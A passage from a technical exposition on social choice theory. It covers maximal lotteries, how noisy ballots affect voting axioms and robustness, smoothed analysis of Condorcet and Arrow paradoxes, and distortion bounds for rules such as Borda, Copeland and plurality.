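The theorem also requires that when several lotteries tie, the rule allows any mixture of them. Ties must be rare, so that an arbitrarily small change in the ballots can break them. The rule must be continuous, meaning that if a sequence of elections converges and the chosen lotteries converge too, the rule allows the limiting lottery in the limiting election. The jump from (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0, 1, 0) is compatible with this condition because both lotteries are maximal at the tie. Finally, a single voter choosing between two options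 must get the one she prefers.

With two options, the axioms force the rule to follow the majority. Brandl and colleagues show that composition consistency makes the options' names irrelevant. It also means that if the rule allows a true mixture of two options, it must allow every mixture of them, including certainty for either. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer x to y and the rule gives y some chance. Then it must also allow y with certainty. The rule also chooses y with certainty when nobody prefers x. Any electorate in which between 0 and 60 per cent prefer x is a blend of these two electorates, so by population consistency the rule allows y there too. By symmetry, it allows x whenever between 40 and 100 per cent prefer x. Between 40 and 60 per cent it would allow both, which contradicts the requirement that ties be rare.

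The proof for more options is long, and it starts by assuming, for contradiction, that a rule satisfying the axioms chooses a non-maximal lottery for some set of ballots. This assumption yields a region of elections, around the one in which every ranking is equally common, where the rule allows an even lottery over at least two options. But the axioms also force the rule to choose the Condorcet winner in elections close to that one. The rule would then have to allow both outcomes in part of the region, which contradicts the requirement that ties be rare. So every lottery that the rule chooses must be maximal. Continuity and the condition on mixtures then show that the rule allows every maximal lottery.

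The version of the theorem in the earlier comparison of rules replaces composition consistency with clone invariance and Condorcet consistency.

### Which axioms carry over to underlying preferences?

All these axioms hold for the recorded ballots. Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries satisfy population and composition consistency even when individual ballots are cyclic. If the ballots contain mistakes, a council will also want to know whether the axioms hold for voters' underlying preferences.

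The table treats the noise and the maximal lottery as a single rule that takes voters' underlying preferences as input. It assumes a large electorate and, for constant flips, an error rate below one half.

| Property for underlying preferences | Constant flips | Mallows | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population consistency | yes | yes | yes |
| Condorcet consistency | yes | no | no |
| Clone invariance | yes | no | only for clones with equal utility |
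| Zero probability for an option if everyone prefers another | yes | yes | yes |

Constant flips leave the lottery unchanged, so they preserve all its properties. Condorcet consistency fails under the other two models, as the 55:45 and 60:40 examples show.

Population consistency still holds because noise affects each voter separately. If two towns merge, each recorded margin in the merged town is the average of the two towns' recorded margins, weighted by population. A lottery with no negative expected margin in either town therefore has none in the merged town. This argument requires only that merging the towns does not change how often residents make mistakes.

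Clone invariance fails under Mallows noise in the 55:45 example. Options b and c are next to each other on every underlying ranking, so they are clones. Without c, the maximal lottery chooses a, but with c it chooses b. Composition consistency also fails, because it implies clone invariance. By the characterisation theorem, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. Mallows noise preserves population consistency, so it cannot change the lottery without breaking composition consistency.

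Under Bradley–Terry noise, adding an option never changes the win rates among the others. If every voter gives two clones the same utility, the clones have identical margins against every other option, and clone invariance holds. Clone invariance can fail when the clones are neighbours on every ranking but differ in utility.

In an extension of the 60:40 example, the council can also offer b′, a clone of b. The majority's utilities are 0.5 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.35 for b′. The minority's are 0.9 for b, 0.15 for b′ and 0.1 for a. If the council offers only a and b′, a wins 58 per cent of recorded comparisons and the maximal lottery chooses it. If the council adds b, the lottery chooses b, although 60 per cent of voters prefer a to both b and b′.

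Fishburn (1984) showed in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* that, without noise, a maximal lottery never selects an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. The last row of the table extends this result to noisy ballots. Suppose every voter truly prefers x to y. Under all three noise models, x then has at least as high an expected margin as y against every option, and a higher one against x and y. If a maximal lottery gave y any probability, moving that probability to x would produce a lottery with a positive expected margin against every lottery that includes x or y. The new lottery includes x, so it would have a positive expected margin against itself, which is impossible because that margin is always zero. A maximal lottery must therefore give y probability zero. Random dictatorship can still select y when ballots are noisy, as the five-voter election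 with Mallows noise showed.

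## How often does noise change the result, and can it remove paradoxes?

Expected win rates determine the result only when the electorate is large and no contest is very close. In other elections, a few mistaken ballots can change the winner by chance. How often this happens depends on the voting rule, but ranking the rules by their most fragile elections gives almost the opposite order from ranking them by typical elections.

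### One mistaken swap

*On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007) treats an error as a swap of two neighbouring options on one ballot. With n voters and m options, there are n(m − 1) possible swaps. The robustness of a rule in a given election is the share of these swaps that leave the winner unchanged. The rule's overall robustness is its lowest share in any election.

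The five-voter election, where three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, has ten possible swaps. Plurality elects a, and the winner changes only if one of a's three supporters swaps a and b, so its robustness here is 7/10. The same is true of Copeland. Borda elects b by 7 points to 6, but seven of the ten swaps produce a tie between a and b, so its robustness is only 3/10 if ties go to a.

The table gives bounds on overall robustness. Veto elects the option with the fewest last places. Bucklin counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some option has a majority. Minimax elects the option whose worst pairwise result is the least bad.

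| Rule | Robustness with m options | With ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) | at least 89% |
| Bucklin | at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) | at least 89% |
| Plurality with a run-off | at least (m − 2.5)/(m − 1) | at least 83% |
| Copeland, minimax | at most 1/(m − 1) | at most 11% |
| Borda | at most 1/m | at most 10% |

Plurality does well because it counts only first choices, and only one of the m − 1 possible swaps on each ballot changes the first choice. Under Borda, every swap moves a point from one option to another, so in a perfect tie any swap that promotes a losing option makes it the winner. Such a tie occurs when equal groups of voters rank the options in rotation, as in a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Copeland's worst case is also a tie, which occurs when voters come in pairs with opposite rankings.

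If a rule has robustness ρ to one swap, it keeps its winner after k random swaps with probability at least ρ^k. For plurality with ten options, this lower bound is about 55 per cent after five swaps but below 0.001 per cent after 100. The bound is therefore of little use when noise affects every ballot.

### Typical elections

In *On the Robustness of Winners*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020) generated 800 elections with ten options and 100 voters each, using a range of statistical models. They made random swaps and counted how many it took before the original winner won less than half the time. Borda winners usually survived more swaps than plurality winners.

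Suppose 50 voters rank a first and b second, while 49 rank b first and a last. Plurality elects a by one vote. If any of the 50 swaps the top two options, b wins. But a gains a vote from one of b's supporters only if it moves from last place to first on that ballot. A plurality winner also has the most first-place votes to lose. Under Borda, most options are about as likely to gain a point from a random swap as to lose one.

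*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) compares five voting rules under Mallows noise. Copeland and Borda winners were the most robust, followed by those of Bucklin, the single transferable vote (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places) and plurality. The gap was widest in elections where voters' rankings were completely random. In those elections, a plurality winner's chance of winning fell below 50% after about four or five swaps per ballot, compared with about nine for Copeland and Borda winners.

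A robust winner is not always desirable. Suppose just over half the voters share one ranking and the rest have its exact reverse. Plurality's winner is safe from its main rival because the winner's supporters rank that rival last, but Copeland's winner can easily lose to the option just below it in the majority's ranking. Boehmer and colleagues argue that a winner with such a slim majority should not be very secure, so they count Copeland's fragility here in its favour.

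They also applied the method to 38 seasons of Formula 1 motor racing, treating each race as a voter that ranks the drivers. The 2007 champion won by one point and would have lost the title 22 per cent of the time with an average of five random swaps across the whole season. The 2008 champion also won by one point but remained the most likely winner under much heavier noise, so the lead in points is a poor guide to how robust a win is to noise.

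A council could run the same simulation on its own ballots to see how easily more noise would change the recorded result. Because those ballots already contain noise, the simulation would not show how likely the recorded result is to differ from the result under residents' underlying preferences.

### Errors on every ballot

Kahng and colleagues modelled stakeholders' preferences about food donations. They wanted a rule that gives the same order on the predicted rankings as on the true ones, and they assumed that the predictions have independent Mallows noise.

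Their guarantee for Borda depends on how far apart two options really are. If one option's true score is higher by at least 2s points per voter, the chance that noise puts the two in the wrong order, or ties them, is at most

2 · (8e · s · φ^s / (1 − φ))^n,

where n is the number of voters and e is about 2.718. With φ = 0.5, a gap of 20 points per voter and only ten voters, this is less than 1 in 2,000.

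The proof starts from the fact that Mallows noise moves an option down by s or more places on a single ballot with probability at most φ^s/(1 − φ), so big moves are rare. For the option's average score to fall by s points, the errors on all n ballots must move it down by a total of ns places. Since the errors are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

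With 40 options, a gap of 20 points is about half the largest possible, so the guarantee covers only large differences. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Borda did much better than the guarantee. When the true rankings clustered around one order, no pair of options changed places at φ = 0.3 or below. At φ = 0.9, the closest pairs changed places almost half the time, but the error rate fell quickly as the gap grew. The pattern was similar when the electorate was split between two opposite orders.

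No such guarantee is possible for rules that, like Copeland, are pairwise-majority consistent, meaning that if the majorities form a ranking, the rule returns it. Kahng and colleagues prove this using an electorate like the one in the earlier 55:45 example, where Mallows noise reverses a majority. For any φ between 0 and 1 and any three or more options, they can choose the sizes of the two groups of voters so that the noise causes this reversal. Adding voters in the same proportions only makes the reversal more certain.

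Procaccia and colleagues find Borda fragile and Kahng and colleagues find it robust, and both results are correct because they cover different cases. The low robustness comes from a perfectly tied election, where one swap is bound to change the result. The later guarantee requires a gap in the true scores, which excludes ties and near-ties. It also concerns errors on many ballots, which can cancel out, unlike a single swap.

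Copeland's high ranking in Boehmer and colleagues' simulations does not contradict Kahng and colleagues' proof either. That proof needs an electorate where one group ranks two options next to each other and the other group ranks them far apart, and the simulated elections seldom had such a lopsided pattern.

### Electorates with no clear majority

Kalai (2010), in *Noise sensitivity and chaos in social choice theory*, studies large electorates whose preferences are completely random. With two options, the result is then usually close. Among a million voters, the typical lead is about 1,000 votes. If each voter reverses their answer with probability 1 per cent, about 10,000 answers change, but most of the changes cancel out and the lead typically moves by only about 200 votes. A standard formula gives the chance that the winner changes as

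arccos(1 − 2q)/π,

where q is the flip probability. For q = 0.01 this is 6.4 per cent, and it stays at 6.4 per cent however many more people vote.

Kalai contrasts this stability with rules he calls completely chaotic. Under these rules, if even a tiny fraction of voters randomly change their preferences, the new result becomes unrelated to the old one as the electorate grows. Some forms of majority voting with many levels are completely chaotic.

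Suppose voters form committees of three, each committee's majority casts one vote in a higher committee of three, and so on until one winner remains. Changing one vote changes a committee's result when the other two members disagree, which happens half the time. Any of the three votes could change, so a small chance of change grows by a factor of about 1.5 at each level. If each ballot has a 1 per cent chance of changing (q = 0.01), the final result changes 26 per cent of the time after ten levels, or about 59,000 voters. After 15 levels, or about 14 million voters, it changes 43 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the results with and without noise were unrelated.

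Dictatorship, however, is more stable than majority rule. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that it is the most stable of all rules that give two options equal chances when preferences are random. With one fixed dictator, the result changes only when that voter's answer does, which is 1 per cent of the time here. Stability therefore matters little unless the rule also gives other voters a say.

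For ranked ballots, *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) conjectures that Borda is the most stable rule among those that never elect a Condorcet loser and give no voter much influence. It makes no conjecture about rules that must elect the Condorcet winner.

### Can noise prevent majority cycles?

Cycles are also more common under Kalai's chaotic rules. With three options there are eight possible combinations of pairwise results, and two of them are cycles. When voters' rankings are random, a chaotic rule makes all eight equally likely, so it produces a cycle 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for simple majority.

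Smoothed analysis adds noise to the worst preferences an adversary can find, rather than assuming that preferences are completely random, which real ones are not. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) uses it to study Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle. The adversary chooses a probability distribution for each voter's ballot from a fixed set, such as the Mallows distributions centered on any ranking. Each distribution must give every ranking at least some minimum probability, and voters' errors must be independent.

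Xia proves that, as the electorate grows, the probability of a majority cycle either vanishes exponentially fast or does not vanish at all. It vanishes if no mixture of the distributions available to the adversary produces a cycle, even one that includes ties. Otherwise, the adversary can keep the probability above a fixed positive level in arbitrarily large electorates.

The paradox vanishes, for example, if all voters share the underlying ranking a, b, c and have Mallows noise, because every mixture then has majorities for a over b, b over c and a over c. It remains if the adversary can choose any underlying ranking. Suppose equal thirds of the electorate rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Without noise, each of the three majorities in the cycle is 66.7 per cent. Mallows noise with φ = 0.5 shrinks each to 52.4 per cent, so in a large electorate the recorded ballots almost certainly still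 produce a cycle.

When noise removes a cycle from the recorded ballots, the voters' underlying disagreement remains. In Brandt's cyclic example, the same amount of noise makes b the recorded Condorcet winner in a large electorate, but 60 per cent of voters still truly prefer a to b.

Noise helps more with a different impossibility. If one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, a rule can choose a single winner only by tossing a coin or favouring one of the voters or options. Xia proves that the probability that suitable rules avoid this problem tends to 1 as the electorate grows.

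How quickly the chance of unequal treatment shrinks depends on how the rule breaks ties. If the adversary can make all rankings equally likely on average, the chance that Borda with alphabetical tie-breaking favours an option can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. Xia proposes breaking ties with the most common ranking among those that appear on a number of ballots no other ranking matches. With four options, the chance of unequal treatment then shrinks at least as fast as 1/n⁶.

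### Thick and thin regions

*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, by Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, explains geometrically which other problems noise removes. Each electorate corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each ranking. In a large electorate, independent errors average out, so the noisy ballots land close to a predictable point. With little noise, that point is close to the original one.

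If a rule violates a property in one electorate and in all similar ones, a little noise cannot remove the violation, because the noisy ballots still form a similar electorate. One example is a large town with the same proportions of ballots as the five-voter election, where Borda passes over the Condorcet winner, a. Under Mallows noise with φ = 0.1, voters swap neighbouring options 9 per cent of the time. Option a still wins 55 per cent of comparisons with b and 63 per cent with c, but Borda still chooses b. The violation becomes more certain as the town grows.

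Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas find that, for every rule and property in the following table, if the rule violates the property at all, there are electorates where the chance of a violation tends to 1 under light noise.

| Property | Rules that still violate it under light noise |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Plurality, Borda, veto |
| Majority: elect any option that more than half the voters rank first | Borda, veto |
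| Population consistency | Copeland, minimax |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | All of these rules |

Other violations occur only at or near a tie. Electorates with an exact tie lie on the boundary between the regions where different options win, and noise is unlikely to leave the ballots on that boundary. Suppose a million residents are evenly split between two options and each reverses their answer with probability 0.2. The number of votes for each option then typically varies by about 400, which reduces the probability of an exact tie from 100 per cent to only 0.1 per cent.

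With noise, plurality, Borda, veto and minimax therefore satisfy resolvability, the requirement that a rule choose a single winner. Copeland still fails it because its scores don't depend on the size of majorities. In the electorate split into equal thirds, each option wins one pairwise contest before and after the noise, so Copeland's three-way tie remains.

Noise also makes it unlikely that a small group of voters can change the result. In the town of a million, the chance that ten voters could do so is about 2 per cent. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas prove that this chance tends to zero for all the rules in the table, provided the group grows more slowly than √n. A group that cannot change the result cannot gain by lying (a group version of strategyproofness) or by staying at home (participation), and cannot make an option win by ranking it lower (monotonicity).

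Despite these results, someone who votes before knowing how the noise will affect the ballots may still gain a little on average by exaggerating instead of being honest, because there is a small chance that the election will be close. Random dictatorship removes this incentive under Mallows noise.

### How many voters does it take?

For some rules, noise breaks ties reliably only in an enormous electorate. The general bounds depend on the probability of the least likely ranking that noise can produce. If that probability falls by a factor of 10, the bounds require 1,000 times as many voters for the same assurance. Under Mallows noise, this ranking is a complete reversal of the voter's true ranking, and with ten options and φ = 0.25, its probability is less than 1 in 10²⁷.

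Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas therefore derive separate bounds for Mallows noise. For plurality and Borda, the sufficient number of voters grows only as a power of the number of options, but for veto and minimax, the number needed grows exponentially.

Suppose the rule is veto and every voter's true top two options are a and b. The two tie unless at least one voter mistakenly ranks one of them last. With m options, each voter makes this mistake with probability at most φ^(m − 2). For ten options and φ = 0.25, that is about 1 in 65,000, so in a town of 1,000 voters a and b still tie at least 98 per cent of the time. If every other option is ranked last by at least one voter, a voter who prefers a can then make it the only winner by falsely ranking b last.

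Minimax has a similar problem because Mallows noise seldom reverses options far apart on a ballot. With six options, if φ halves, doubling the number of voters is enough to preserve the bounds for plurality and Borda, but the minimum number needed rises about 16-fold for veto and eightfold for minimax.

Most swaps do not affect the result under veto. This is an advantage in the robustness measure of Procaccia and colleagues but a disadvantage here, because small errors are unlikely to break a tie.

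### A trivial escape from Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem has a version for rules that choose a winner instead of a ranking. With three or more options, no such rule can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, always elect an option that every voter ranks first, and avoid having a dictator, a voter whose first choice always wins. Adding noise does not make any of the rules in the table satisfy independence, so one might expect the theorem to hold with noise too.

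Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas show that it does not, but for an uninteresting reason. A rule could elect Anna's first choice on every possible set of ballots except one. Because of that exception, Anna is not a dictator by definition. In a large noisy electorate, that one set of ballots almost never occurs, so the rule almost always satisfies the other two conditions, as a dictatorship would.

Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas therefore propose a stricter condition. On any set of ballots, each voter must be able to submit some ranking that makes their own first choice lose. Anna's rule almost always fails this condition, since her first choice wins almost whatever she submits. They leave open whether noise can overcome Arrow's theorem under this condition.

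## How much welfare can each rule lose?

Noise can change the winner with little loss of welfare, and a rule can lose a lot of welfare even when it counts every ballot correctly. Distortion measures how much a rule can lose in the worst case. It is the highest ratio, across all electorates, of the best option's average utility to the average utility that the rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 1 always chooses the best option, while a rule with a distortion of 4 can leave voters with as little as a quarter of the utility they could have had.

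### Rankings without noise

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006, for voters who rank the options without error. Rankings don't show how much voters care, so a rule can lose most of the possible welfare. Suppose half of a town values a at 1 and b at 0, while the other half values b at 0.01 and a at 0. The vote is tied, and if the rule chooses b, average utility is 0.005 instead of 0.5, a ratio of 100. The ratio grows without limit as 0.01 is replaced by smaller positive numbers. To exclude such cases, researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

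Even then, Copeland, Borda and maximal lotteries can lose almost all welfare. Suppose a third of voters rank a first, a third b and a third c, and everybody ranks d second. Two-thirds of voters prefer d to each of the other options, so d is the Condorcet winner, and it is also the Borda winner. But each voter may value her favourite at almost 1 and d at almost 0. Option d then has an average utility near 0, while a, b and c each have about 1/3. The distortion of all three rules is therefore unbounded.

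Plurality does well in this election because it ignores second places. With m options, a plurality winner has at least 1/m of the first places. A voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m to her, since her utilities add up to 1. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m². No option's average utility can exceed 1, so plurality's distortion is at most m². No deterministic rule (one that doesn't use lotteries) can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Alipour and Goyal point out how badly this result fits with the usual low opinion of plurality, a rule that discards most of each ranking and lets similar options split the vote. Random dictatorship's distortion grows in proportion to m^1.5.

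A second version of the theory treats voters and options as points on a map. Distortion is then the voters' average distance from the winner under the rule, divided by the lowest possible average distance. Goyal and Sarmasarkar cite earlier proofs that random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 and Copeland has a distortion of 5, so drawing one ballot at random gives a better guarantee than comparing every pair of options.

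The bound of 3 has a short proof. Let b be the best option, i the voter drawn and w her favourite. Any voter j could reach w by travelling to b, then to i, then to w, so

d(j, w) ≤ d(j, b) + d(b, i) + d(i, w) ≤ d(j, b) + 2 · d(i, b).

The last step holds because i is at least as close to her favourite as to b. Averaging over i and j gives at most three times the average distance to b.

### Utilities with noise

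Plackett–Luce noise changes the recorded comparisons in the election where everybody ranks d second. With a steadiness β of 5, the third of voters who love a rank it above d 99 per cent of the time. The other voters barely distinguish a from d, so they rank a higher about half the time. Option a then beats d in about 66 per cent of recorded comparisons. Options b and c beat d by the same margin, so none of the three rules chooses d.

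This improvement depends on the link between noise and strength of preference. Under constant-flip or Mallows noise, voters who rank d just above a keep that order more often than not, even if they care little about it. Option d still beats every other option, and distortion remains unbounded.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied voters who answer pairwise comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, but not that they add up to 1. Their main bound, here called K, is

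K = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Alipour and Goyal added results for Copeland, plurality and random dictatorship, and a new bound for Borda. All the results in the table are for very large electorates.

| Rule | Distortion without noise (utilities add up to 1) | Distortion with noise (utilities from 0 to 1) | With noise, at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | unbounded | exactly K | 2.5 |
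| Copeland | unbounded | at most 2K | 2.5 to 5.1 |
| Borda | unbounded | at most 2K | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Plurality | proportional to m² | at least about half of m or of e^β, whichever is smaller, minus 1 | at least 73 with 149 or more options |
| Random dictatorship | proportional to m^1.5 | grows in proportion to m | at least 19 with 100 options |

The bounds for the first three rules do not depend on the number of options. They require only the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs, while the bounds for plurality and random dictatorship require the full Plackett–Luce model. When β is large, Copeland and Borda can both lose a factor of nearly β, so 2K is close to the best possible bound for them.

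Plurality's losses come from vote splitting. Suppose there are 200 options and β is 5. Two per cent of voters value option w at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 98 per cent value w at 0 and all 199 other options at 1. Option w gets 0.9 per cent of first places and each of the others gets 0.5 per cent, so w wins. Its average utility is 0.02, while every other option's is 0.98.

Ballot mistakes caused the loss in the 101-option example, but random dictatorship can lose welfare even when ballots are accurate. Suppose 99 equal groups each value their own favourite at 1 and the other groups' favourites at 0, and everyone values one further option at 0.3. That compromise is the best choice, but it seldom tops a ballot. At β = 5, random dictatorship gives an average utility of 0.015, about a twentieth of the compromise's 0.3. Perfectly accurate ballots would lower the average further,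 because the compromise would never come first.

Lotteries have an advantage over deterministic rules that use only the direction of each majority, or margins rounded to a fixed precision. Alipour and Goyal prove that every such deterministic rule has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large, compared with β/2 for maximal lotteries. It is an open question whether a deterministic rule that uses exact margins could do better. The gap between maximal lotteries and Borda can be far wider if an AI model must also stay close to its starting point.

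### Why maximal lotteries lose at most a factor of K

If the probability of preferring x to y were a straight-line function of the difference in utility, win rates would reveal which option had the higher average utility. The logistic curve bends, but Gölz and colleagues trap it between straight lines. Write U(x) for the average utility of x, and let

s = 1/(1 + e^(−β)) − 1/2.

This is how far above one half a voter's probability rises when she compares an option worth 1 to her with an option worth 0. At β = 5, s is 0.493. Their linearisation lemma states that

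win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · U(x) − s · U(y).

To prove it, take one voter and let g = u(x) − u(y). If g is positive or zero, the logistic curve bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4. The voter's probability of choosing x therefore exceeds one half by at most (β/4)g. If g is negative, the curve bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line joining its values at g = −1 and g = 0, which has slope s. The excess over one half is then at most s · g.

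Since s is at most β/4 and utilities are nonnegative, both limits are at most (β/4) · u(x) − s · u(y). In the first case, changing the coefficient of u(y) from β/4 to s can only raise the limit. In the second, changing the coefficient of u(x) from s to β/4 does the same. Averaging over voters gives the lemma.

The bound on maximal lotteries now takes two lines. A maximal lottery p has an expected margin of at least zero against every option, including the best one, b. Its average win rate over b is therefore at least one half. Applying the lemma to each option in the lottery gives

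0 ≤ (β/4) · U(p) − s · U(b), and so U(b)/U(p) ≤ (β/4)/s = K.

The same argument shows that if one option beats another, the loser's average utility is at most K times the winner's. If a Copeland winner w loses to the best option b, then w beats some option y that beats b, since otherwise b would have more wins. Applying the two-option bound twice shows that b's average utility is at most K² times w's. Alipour and Goyal prove the bound of 2K by separating two cases.

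If y has at least half of b's average utility, then w's average utility is at least 1/K of y's, and so at least 1/(2K) of b's. If y has less than half, w and b can each be compared with an imaginary option worth 0 to everyone. The win rate of w over y exceeds the imaginary option's by at most (β/4) · U(w), because the curve is never steeper than β/4. The win rate of b over y exceeds the imaginary option's by at least s · (U(b) − U(y)), which is more than s · U(b)/2. Since w wins at least half its comparisons with y and b wins at most half, (β/4) · U(w) must be larger than s · U(b)/2, which again limits the loss to a factor of 2K. A similar argument, averaged over all the other options, works for Borda.

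### A small intense minority

Gölz and colleagues show that no rule can beat K if each voter answers only one comparison. Their proof uses an electorate in which a few voters care a lot and many care a little.

Suppose β is 5 and there are many options. About 20 per cent of voters value a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 per cent value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When the council asks about a and some other option, the minority choose a 99 per cent of the time. The majority barely mind, so they choose a 38 per cent of the time. Together, these answers give a a win rate of

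0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50.

With a minority of 19.9 per cent, a's win rate against each other option is exactly one half. Every other pair is also tied, because voters value those options equally. The answers therefore look like coin tosses on every pair, and no rule can distinguish a from the other options. If we vary which option plays the part of a and the list of options is long, any rule will almost always miss a in at least some versions of the electorate. Yet a's average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for every other option.

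The ratio here is 2.5, and it approaches K as the majority's utility falls from 0.1 towards zero and the minority shrinks with it. Welfare is lost because the minority's votes are already nearly certain. Their preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their voting probability only four times as far from one half.

If each voter answers several questions, a rule might identify alternative *a* from the pattern of answers, since some voters would choose it almost every time. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to this case only for rules that give a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, as Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries all do. They change the electorate slightly so that *a* loses every pairwise contest, and these rules must then almost never choose it.

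### Why the bound improves as noise increases

One might expect noisier voters to make larger losses possible, but K falls as β falls.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.02 |

When β is small, every voter stays on the middle part of the logistic curve, which is nearly straight. Win rates then follow

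win rate of x over y ≈ 1/2 + (β/4) · (U(x) − U(y)).

When β is small, a voter who cares ten times as much moves the win rate about ten times as far, so the option with the higher average utility wins. When β is large, voters with strong and moderate preferences all answer almost consistently, so the count barely reflects the difference between them. As β approaches zero, the bound of 2K for Copeland and Borda falls only to 2. Gölz and colleagues had already proved a bound of K² for Borda, which falls to 1 in the same limit and is the better of the two when β is below about 3.8.

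A lower β requires more voters. Suppose two options differ by 0.1 in average utility. At β = 1 the better option's win rate is about 52.5 per cent, and about 1,600 answers are enough to put that two standard errors above one half. At β = 0.1 the win rate is about 50.25 per cent, which takes about 160,000 answers, and at β = 0 no number of answers would help. In Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for a finite number of voters, the allowance for sampling error is roughly proportional to 1/(β√n), so halving β requires four times as many voters to keep the allowance the same. The allowance also grows quickly if some options are seldom compared.

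A council could not exploit this result by scrambling the ballots after the vote, because that would add only constant-flip noise, which carries no information about strength of preference.

### Distances with noise

Goyal and Sarmasarkar make the noise depend on the ratio of two distances. A voter ranks x above y with probability

d(y)^θ / (d(x)^θ + d(y)^θ),

where d(x) and d(y) are her distances from the two options and θ, like β, is higher for steadier voters. At θ = 2, a voter who is twice as far from y as from x prefers x 80 per cent of the time. Using ratios means that the choice between miles and kilometres makes no difference, which would not be true of a logistic curve applied to differences in distance.

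At θ = 2, Copeland's distortion is at most 2, compared with 5 when there is no noise. To see why noise helps, suppose half the voters live at option a and half live midway between a and b. Without noise, the second group might all break their ties in favour of b, splitting the vote evenly. If b then won, voters' average distance to b would be three times their average distance to a. With noise, each voter in the second group is equally likely to vote for a or b, so a gets 75 per cent of the vote on average.

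By contrast, the distortion of random dictatorship grows with the number of options, m. At θ = 2 it is at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2, which is 6 with 101 options. Suppose every voter but one is at option b, and the other 100 options are all at a single point one mile away. The remaining voter is a tenth of a mile from b, towards the others. Her ballot would rank b above any single rival 99 per cent of the time, but with 100 rivals it puts one of them first 55 per cent of the time. Her ballot is rarely drawn, but if it is drawn and has a rival first, the winning option is a mile from every other voter. The expected total distance is 6.5 times the minimum. The proof of the bound of 3 fails here because it assumes that the drawn voter is at least as close to the recorded first choice as to b.

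Noise also lowers Borda's distortion. Without noise it is 2m − 1, but at θ = 2 or below it stays under a fixed limit however many options there are. Above θ = 2, where voters are steadier, it grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ), which is √m at θ = 4. Plurality's distortion grows in proportion to m with or without noise.

Plurality Veto gives each option one point per first-place vote, then has voters take turns removing a point from the surviving option they like least. Without noise, its distortion is 3, the lowest any deterministic rule can achieve. At θ = 2 it loses this advantage, because its distortion grows at least as fast as the cube root of m.

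### How much depends on the assumptions?

The utility bounds assume that every voter has the same β. If β varies, the proof of the lemma still works, but it must use the highest β for the tangent and the lowest for s. When β ranges from 1 to 10, the bound for maximal lotteries rises to 10.8, more than twice the bound when every voter has a β of 10.

An electorate can come close to this limit. Suppose 34 per cent of residents value a at 1 and b at 0, but find the ballot confusing and have a β of 1. The other 66 per cent value b at 0.05 and a at 0, and have a β of 10. Option b wins 50.2 per cent of comparisons, although a's average utility is ten times as high. The confused voters choose a only 73 per cent of the time, which affects the count in the same way as a weak preference would.

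Limiting utility to between 0 and 1 also matters. Only β multiplied by the range of utilities affects the answers, so doubling the range has the same effect on K as doubling β. A β of 5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people would choose the worst imaginable option over the best. Gölz and colleagues suggest 1 per cent as an illustration, which gives a β of 4.6 and a K of 2.34.

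The choice of zero is harder to justify. Alipour and Goyal acknowledge that voters in this model compare differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio of utilities. In the example with the 20 per cent minority, average utility is 0.2 for a and 0.08 for the others. Adding 0.5 to every voter's utility for every option would not change any answers, and voters would still lose an average of 0.12 if another option were chosen instead of a, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2.

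For the same reason, the ratio and the loss in average utility are largest in different electorates. The ratio approaches K only as both averages approach zero. Among tied electorates of this kind at β = 5, the loss is largest, at about 0.21, when the majority values the other options at 0.35, where the ratio is only about 2.

### Typical electorates

Distortion measures a rule's welfare loss in the worst electorate, which may be very unusual. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) instead studies large populations whose utilities follow a statistical pattern.

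In his model, voters can have any rankings. Each voter draws one utility per option from a common distribution and assigns the highest to her first choice, the next highest to her second, and so on. Some voters may care more than others overall, as long as this is independent of everything else in the model, so voters with one ranking cannot have systematically stronger preferences than voters with another.

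Under these assumptions, the expected utility of the option a voter ranks in a given place is the same for every voter. A rule can award these expected utilities as points. In a large electorate, an option's average score will then be close to its average utility. Pivato proves that the probability of this rule choosing an option within any fixed distance of the best tends to 1 as the population grows.

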